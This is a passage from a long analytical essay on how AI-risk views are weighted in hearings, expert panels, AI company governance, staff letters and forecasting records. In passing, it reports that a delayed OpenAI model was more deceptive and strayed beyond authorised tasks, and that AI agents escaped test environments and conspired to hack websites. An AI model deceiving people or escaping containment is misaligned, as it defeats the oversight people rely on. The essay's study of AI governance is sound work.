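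Fame helps people on both sides get invited. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees may use celebrity witnesses to attract media coverage. Schmidt and Altman are famous, but so are some of the people most worried about AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Being known to Congress also leads to more invitations. Thierer testified in the House more than once in 2025, and both Dragos and the AI Now Institute appear on two of the witness lists described here.

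It is harder to say whether hearings favour extreme views, because nobody has compared witnesses' estimates of AI risk with those of the wider field. Some of the hearings described here leaned towards alarm, some towards reassurance and some towards neither, depending on what the chair wanted to discuss, so a consistent bias towards one extreme is unlikely. Witnesses across many hearings may still be more divided than the field, because each party picks people to support its case and few politicians need a witness who is unsure.

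### How AI panels choose members and settle disagreements

Unlike witnesses, who have minutes to speak, the members of an expert panel have months and must write a text together. Three international efforts on AI do this under quite different rules.

| | Who takes part | Who controls the text | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Experts recruited under a chair, with advisers nominated by about 30 governments and by international bodies | The chair and the writers | The report describes the competing views |
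| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 people whom the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The members | Largely for the members to settle |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | Participants comment on drafts, and companies can refuse to sign |

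Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Critics can easily object to its chair, Bengio, because he is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. The main safeguard is that government nominees and outside reviewers comment on the drafts, although the writers keep full discretion over the content and don't have to agree on a single estimate. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

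This protects dissenters on both sides, but it does not show how many experts hold each view. Three positions listed in one sentence look equally common. If a tenth of experts held one of them, a reader who assumed equal shares would overestimate its support more than threefold. A panel that treats each view fairly can therefore make rare views seem more common than they are, as can a hearing that gives each side a witness.

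The UN panel's rules put more emphasis on where members come from. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel in August 2025 allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The cap limits Americans and Chinese to 5% of the seats each, far below their share of AI researchers. That is a distortion if the panel should represent the research field, but reasonable if it should represent everyone AI affects. The rules balance regions and genders but not opinions about risk, so they would allow a panel whose members were nearly all alarmed or nearly all relaxed.

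The Code of Practice, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, began more like a consultation. From September 2024, the European Commission's AI Office brought participants together in four working groups. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each, and finished the Code in July 2025. Participants had volunteered, so self-selection shaped the comments, but the chairs did not have to count each comment as a vote.

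Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory objected that this gave the industry privileged access. A defender could answer that the chairs needed to know what was technically feasible. The companies had another advantage because the Code was voluntary. They could make it less useful by refusing to sign, while a civil society group that disliked the text could only complain or walk out. The drafters knew this as they wrote. Meta did refuse, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

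### Can consensus hide a real danger?

Critics of vocal minorities often want to replace them with expert consensus, but a panel that waits for agreement can also make a danger look smaller than most of its members believe it is.

Requiring unanimity does not necessarily have this effect on its own. Suppose eight members of a panel put the chance of a disaster at 5%, one at 0.1% and one at 40%. If everyone must accept the wording, the sceptic will block "at least 5%" and the most worried member will block "at most 5%". The panel can agree only that the chance is between 0.1% and 40%, which is vague but not reassuring.

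Expert panels tend to understate a risk if their members fear a false alarm more than a missed one. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013) that climate scientists have this fear, and called the resulting tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint, scepticism and calm, so they demand stronger proof of a dramatic finding than of a dull one.

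Sea level is the best-known test. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The top of the range looked much lower partly because the new figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists did not yet know how to model. Anyone who read only the headline range was in effect treating that contribution as zero, although the IPCC had not concluded that the ice was safe.

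Later evidence mostly supports the charge that the IPCC understated sea-level rise. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with a best estimate of 2 millimetres in the IPCC's projections. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the likely rise by 2100 at up to about one metre under very high emissions and said it could not rule out two metres.

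The IPCC's wider record is more mixed. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that its temperature projections had matched the observed warming well. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found in 2025 that the IPCC's mid-1990s projections of sea level rise over the following three decades, about 8 centimetres, were close to the 9 that occurred, although the IPCC had underestimated the melting of the ice sheets. The 2007 report also exaggerated a danger when it said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The evidence fits the narrower claim that panels tend to understate dangers they cannot yet quantify, rather than a general bias towards calm.

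The IPCC has a reasonable defence. Its 2007 report stated that its sea-level range excluded faster ice flow because scientists understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper limit. Inventing a number would have made the projection look more complete without making it more accurate. Agreement also has political value, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings later.

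The International AI Safety Report makes a related case for caution but acknowledges its drawback. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on early signs of danger may adopt unnecessary measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The report leaves that choice to policymakers and aims to set out what researchers know and where they disagree.

Predicting much of AI risk is more like predicting the behavior of ice sheets than predicting temperature, because the worst outcomes have no track record from which to calculate a probability. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range and separately described a much worse outcome that scientists considered unlikely but could not rule out. An AI panel could do the same, so that policymakers would see both what the typical expert expects and the danger that worries the minority, without confusing the two.

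## Whose views on risk count inside AI companies?

An AI company can release a model even if many of its staff object, because its rules leave the decision to a few senior people. Other staff can supply evidence, give advice or complain. Members of an expert panel, by contrast, have to agree on a text, or at least on how to describe their disagreement.

### Who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for managing the most severe risks from their models.

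| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts | Staff who test models and safeguards | In-house experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Who advises | Staff reviewers, usually some trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | A council of executives and directors, on long-term questions |
| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Launch Review forum |
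| What the board does | Hears afterwards, with one exception | Can delay or reverse a release | Not stated |
| How staff can object | Named or anonymous reports of breaches | Raising Concerns Policy | Unspecified "escalation procedures" |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for training and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, receive the report and the staff feedback after that decision. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

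Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. They can also decide without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted that the framework did not name them. The main check is the board, which can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

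OpenAI may no longer work quite this way. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). Senior staff in several other teams took over the evaluations, according to Goryachev, who cites the Financial Times. The company was also revising the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

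Outsiders know least about Google DeepMind. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release, but does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the governance section thin. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names the Launch Review forum, which approves models, but not its members.

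OpenAI and Google DeepMind scrutinize training less than release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at or near "Critical", its highest capability level. Under Google DeepMind's framework, someone must accept the risks of a model's use before the company deploys it, but further development requires only adequate security against theft.

### What staff can do if they disagree

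Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) also published a way for employees to ask informal questions about possible breaches. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations or about how the company applies its framework. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so they might learn whether leaders overruled the group.

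These channels work best for catching broken rules. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous even though everyone followed the procedure has no breach to report. At Anthropic, this person can object in the feedback on a Risk Report. The two decision makers and later the board will receive that feedback, but the employee is not guaranteed a vote.

Access to a company's information also helps people influence its decisions on risk. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic cites sensitive information and its growth, which are plausible reasons, but fewer people can now check the report's whole argument.

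### Votes without shares, shares without votes

Formal power at Anthropic does not depend on how vocal people are or how much stock they own. Fortune described the company's ownership structure in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They would keep that vote even if they gave away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do.

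Employees who own ordinary shares gain if a release succeeds, but as shareholders they have almost no say over it. Any influence they have must come from persuading the people in charge or from being hard to replace.

Company leaders can also change the rules. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive argued that such a promise made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Staff who relied on the old pledge had no vote on its removal. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy depends mainly on trust.

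### The July letter

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", about tools to slow AI, is the largest public sample of staff opinion. Its first 1,134 signatories included staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 by early August.

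The share of staff who signed depends on which employees are counted, because Google and Meta employ many people whose work has nothing to do with AI. If the companies had a hypothetical 10,000 people working on AI, the share would be 13%. Measured against a hypothetical 50,000 employees of all kinds, it would be under 3%.

The number of signatures on the letter is a poor measure of how many employees think AI is dangerous. Some employees who didn't sign may not have seen the letter, and others may have found it too weak because they want an immediate halt. Some who did sign may want a way to slow AI development without thinking it needs to be slowed now.

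The letter is also weak evidence of dissent, because many of the bosses agreed with it. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement supporting the letter's aim. A junior researcher at either company risked little by signing, and may have felt some pressure to sign.

Letters can also show employees what their colleagues think. In another letter, on military AI, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff accused US officials of trying to divide the companies. They argued that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

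### Resignations and leaks

Each public resignation reflects one person's views. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

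Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and so knew the subject unusually well. That is a reason to take the criticism seriously, but it does not show how many colleagues shared it. Counting public resignations misses people who leave quietly and people who are just as worried but stay.

Leaks can reveal the views of some employees who stay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff feared leaders would put profit first.

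"Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. If 25 sources all worked at companies with a combined 5,000 employees, they would be 0.5% of the workforce. The sources described their colleagues as well as themselves, so the report may reflect a much wider group, but worried people probably talk most to other worried people. Someone who thinks the models are fine has little reason to contact a journalist. The report also doesn't cover opinion at Google DeepMind or Meta.

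An anonymous survey of employees could settle much of this, but no public one appears to exist. The three companies' governance rules do not provide for surveying employees, and the reports on these disputes cite no poll. The nearest substitute is Field's survey, in which people in industry were the group most inclined to call catastrophic risk overstated. The leaks give the opposite impression. But the survey included only about 18 people from industry, who did not necessarily work at frontier companies and who answered before the events of 2026.

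### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters reported that it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

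Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. The researchers may have been reporting test results, since they run the tests. It could also be that a few of them objected strongly and leaders gave way.

Outsiders know what OpenAI decided, when it announced the decision and what reason it gave, but not what score would have passed, whether OpenAI fixed that score before seeing the results, what its advisers recommended or whether anyone argued for release. Publishing the pass mark in advance would at least let outsiders rule out that someone changed it after seeing the results.

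OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Earlier in September, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Nothing shows that either affected the decision, but the test results could be a genuine reason without being the only one.

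OpenAI's earlier slowdown is easier to explain without staff pressure. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that a coming model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Evidence like this could persuade people who had ignored the most vocal staff.

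Governments can also intervene. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

Publicity probably makes objectors look more successful than they are, because a company has good reason to announce that it held a model back for safety but very little reason to announce that it released one over its staff's objections.

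### Too much influence or too little?

One worry is that outspoken employees influence decisions out of proportion to their numbers. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so a few who threaten to leave can put real pressure on a company. Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September 2026, after public warnings from former researchers and several resignations. But the meeting also followed disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the warnings and resignations influenced him.

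The clearest case of staff overcoming formal power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he returned within days. The signatories made up over 90% of the staff, so they were not a vocal minority. They also had a financial motive, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. They were not trying to slow AI, which suggests that staff can use their power in favour of growth as well as caution.

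The opposite worry is that money and confidentiality keep concerned employees quiet. Anthropic has gone public and OpenAI is preparing to, so employees who warn about risks could lower the value of their own shares. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

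Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. A former employee can therefore call the company reckless, but probably cannot publish the confidential test results behind that judgment. The public then hears a confident conclusion without the data needed to check it, which may make a careful critic sound like an extreme one.

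The second worry has more direct support. Employees have said that agreements silenced them, but there is no public case of a small group of staff forcing a release decision on unwilling leaders. Neither problem has been measured well, and both could exist in the same company if leaders listen to a few senior researchers while junior staff keep their doubts to themselves.

### What happens when worried people leave

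On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged AI company employees who care about safety to quit, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is an outsider, so the post is not evidence of what staff think. But if many safety-minded employees followed his advice, opinion inside the companies would change.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them are seriously worried. Half of the worried people leave, along with 5% of the others. The worried share of the remaining staff falls from 20% to about 12%. Of those who left, 71% were worried, so anyone who judges the company by its former employees would greatly overestimate concern inside it. The company's leaders could later make the opposite mistake if they took the calmer mood among the remaining staff as a sign that the danger had passed.

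New recruits would not necessarily restore the previous share of worried staff. Even if 20% of the replacements were worried, the share would only recover to about 13%, and people who had read the resignation letters might not apply. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, after which it no longer hears their complaints.

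Departures can also persuade those who stay. In the example, 72 of the 760 unworried employees who remain would have to become worried to bring the worried share of staff back to 20%. A respected colleague's resignation might persuade that many, especially if it revealed something they did not know. It could equally make worried staff feel more alone and less willing to speak, as research on silence in groups would suggest.

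Researchers who leave an AI company can later regain influence over it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, according to the foundation. The committee oversees safety across OpenAI, so Christiano may now have more say over its releases than most of the people who build its models.

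## Have the most vocal people been wrong?

Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do have now passed their dates, and the moderate ones mostly underestimated progress, some of them by decades. People who want to give vocal positions less weight often assume that moderate opinion is more accurate, and these results are evidence against that, although forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check.

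### Who underestimated AI

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

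Todd's own forecasts were also too low. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most other forecasters expected less. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

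One forecast nearly came true before the survey closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The survey ran in April and May, and on 8 May, three days before it ended, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure.

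The biggest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran the survey behind *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024. According to Todd, the median answer was that AI would first solve a major unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. AI did so in less than two years. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, list the Navier–Stokes problems, about fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, among those that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

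Some people had expected this much sooner. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, and listeners took it as a joke, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Szegedy had only two data points, chess in the 1990s and Go in the 2010s, so the success may have been partly luck. Experts also disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 was 60%, but the most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

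### Why the middle was wrong

Older forecasts show the same error. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that came true.

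| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on the same surge in AI progress, so they are not independent failures. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

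The clearest bias in these forecasts was about what AI can do in tests, rather than how fast it changes the world. The participants were not generally slow to believe in new technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. An analysis of an earlier tournament for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters had underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

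Moderate opinion has a statistical advantage. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they don't cancel if everyone errs in the same direction. If five people guess 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the median is exactly right when the answer is 40. When the answer is 94, the median is off by 54, and the closest guess is 60, one of the two most extreme.

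Simple extrapolation of existing trends was more accurate than the tournament's individual forecasters, and even the median forecast was not clearly better. Todd similarly explains the later misses by noting that progress had sped up in 2024 and many forecasters expected it to partly slow down again. Someone could therefore make a bold-sounding prediction just by assuming that the recent trend would continue.

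These errors reach governments. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated an expert forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI had exceeded both scores by September. A government that planned around the typical expert's forecast would have had years less to prepare than it expected.

### How the alarmed did

These results rank people by how fast they expected AI to improve, not by how dangerous they thought it was. Some of the company leaders most optimistic about progress are not especially alarmed, so the results do not directly show that people with extreme positions on risk were right.

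A survey of 421 forecasters by the AI Digest, a website, comes closer, because most of them were worried. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly good. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a maths test, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on one test of software engineering (88% against 80.9%) and too low on one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They expected the leading companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

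They did badly on public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Perhaps they overestimated how many people shared their concerns. They did well on benchmarks, but they were forecasting only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to forecast about three years ahead.

*AI 2027*, the best-known alarmed forecast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes companies automating AI research and then building superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step expected to take ten months would take about 15. By July 2026 their estimate had risen to 75%. They were grading their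 own forecast, and other ways of averaging the same predictions gave results as high as 84%. Even so, the scenario was more accurate than many moderate forecasts, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate.

### Failed predictions by prominent people

Famous people have made many bad forecasts, both for and against AI. The table draws on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), and Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* The last row comes from Todd.

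| Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | The number of US radiologists grew by 17% from 2014 to 2023 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | It was not, and Musk now expects superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027 |
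| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code by 2025 | It did not |
| Ed Zitron, AI sceptic, November 2024 | Meta is "kind of a dying company" | Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, AI sceptic | Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of AI breakthroughs in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

AI Forecast Ledger logs 11 prominent predictions and counts one hit among the five it considers settled. That is a harsher verdict on company leaders than Todd's, partly because the site counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. The site also selects the most prominent predictions, which may be worse than average. Some of its measures are also debatable. For example, counting radiologists shows that Hinton was wrong to advise against training them, but not whether software had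 become better at reading scans.

The site overstates the one prediction that came true. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, but he and Paul Christiano both thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16% and Christiano put it below 8%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky's figure was still at least twice Christiano's and about seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, so the result favours the most alarmed of the three. But it is only one event, and people who give events a 2% chance should expect some of them to happen.

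### Why this says little about catastrophe

Someone could predict every benchmark score and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI, because that also depends on how the systems behave, how well safeguards work and how governments respond. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how alarmed they were about long-term dangers. This supports neither side's claim to better judgement, though the test was limited because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

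The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. If someone in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, with the same risk each year, they would have expected a 99.5% chance of reaching 2026 safely. Someone who saw no danger would have said 100%, so four years without a catastrophe barely help us tell who was right. Even a person who put the chance by 2100 at 99% would have expected a 79% chance of reaching 2026. Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test, although nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction. If humanity is still here in the late 2030s, that will count against Nate Soares's view that it probably has less than a decade left.

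Warning signs offer some evidence in the meantime. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities during 2025. According to Epoch AI, they gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, including the last, which even this worried group had thought unlikely. However, the ratings describe what models could help someone do, not harm that has occurred.

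In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many researchers dismissed fears of an AI takeover but said they would worry if AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, or if AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that sceptics respond by demanding new signs. People who named those signs in advance ought to be more worried than they were. How much more depends on how likely the same events would be in a world where people keep control of AI, and nobody knows that likelihood.

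### Should a minority ever count for more than its numbers?

One reason to give a few people more weight is that they may know something others do not. Suppose ten experts agree, from public evidence, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. One of them then sees an internal test result that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. That expert should now put the chance at about 34%. The average of the ten estimates rises only to about 8%, although all ten experts would say about 34% if they had seen the result.

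AI companies do have this kind of information. Lifland and Kokotajlo could not tell whether any company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, because so little about training is public. Private knowledge may also help explain why company leaders forecast AI progress relatively well, though they can also steer their companies towards what they predicted. But the argument supports giving extra weight to people who have seen the evidence, who may not be the most vocal. It also no longer applies once an independent evaluator can examine the test result, because officials can then weigh the result itself. A claim to secret knowledge that nobody can check deserves much less extra weight.

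Another argument is that failing to prevent a disaster can do far more harm than taking an unneeded precaution. If a precaution costs $1 million and would fully prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 1%. A government whose experts all say 5% should act, even though they all think disaster is unlikely. If 90 experts say 0.5% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.5%, too low to justify the precaution, but the average is 2.45%, which is enough. This difference in harm is therefore a good reason not to ignore a minority, but it does not require giving its members' estimates extra weight.

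This reasoning is easy to manipulate. If 99 experts put the chance of disaster at 0.5%, one person who claims to be certain of it raises the average to about 1.5% and triggers the precaution. People can also disagree about which error is worse. Someone who fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first can assign an enormous loss to slowing down, then use the same arithmetic to argue for speeding up.

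The case for listening to the people most affected rests on fairness more than accuracy. A policy that gives 90 people a benefit worth 4 each and harms ten others by 50 each would easily win a vote, yet it would do more harm (500) than good (360). Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs because this group has the most at stake personally, while much of the discussion had come from Fields medallists, AI companies and established professors.

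People with a lot at stake are good judges of what a harm would mean for them, but not necessarily of how likely it is. They can also exaggerate their losses if that gets their views more weight. And having a lot at stake is little reason to give extra weight to those who warn of extinction, since extinction would affect everyone.

Financial interests make forecasters' records harder to judge. Marcus argues that Musk's mistaken forecasts consistently err in the direction that raises the value of Musk's companies, and that journalists should question the motive. Sceptics have incentives too. Luu observes that anger attracts an audience, and objects to AI sceptics who dismiss everyone on the other side as self-interested liars. A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but does not make it false. Company leaders had more to gain from optimism than almost anyone,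 yet Todd found their forecasts only slightly too high.

People at every extreme can use these arguments. Private test results may inform an employee's belief that an unreleased model is safe or a colleague's belief that it is dangerous. A start-up founder facing ruin from regulation and an illustrator facing ruin from AI can both claim to be among the most affected. Officials could guard against favouritism by setting the conditions for extra weight before they know who will benefit. For example, they could give more weight to anyone who lets an independent evaluator check unpublished test results, whether those results are alarming or reassuring.

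## Can structured elicitation give quiet experts their due weight?

In structured expert elicitation, an organiser asks everyone on a panel the same question, collects their numerical judgements separately, and combines them by a stated rule. An expert who would never write to a government can then have as much say as one who testifies every month. But the organiser still decides whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine the answers, and each choice can bias the result.

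### How the procedure works

Suppose a government wants to know how likely AI is to cause a disaster in the next ten years. A typical elicitation would go like this:

1. The organiser chooses experts by a published rule, for example by drawing 100 names at random from the authors of recent AI papers.
2. The organiser defines the quantity. "An AI disaster" is too vague, but people can later check whether a malfunctioning AI system killed at least 1,000 people before 2037.
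3. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
4. The organiser shows everyone all the estimates and reasons, without names.
5. Each expert privately revises the estimate or leaves it alone.
6. The organiser combines the final estimates by a rule chosen before anyone answered.

When panelists give private estimates before any discussion, nobody can steer the group by speaking first, and removing names makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. Asking for reasons brings out facts that only one person knows, which ordinary discussions tend to miss. If everyone on the panel answers and every answer counts equally, each view has an amplification ratio of 1 relative to the panel, but its ratio relative to the whole field depends on who is on the panel.

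### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

The oldest version is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 after five rounds of questionnaires.

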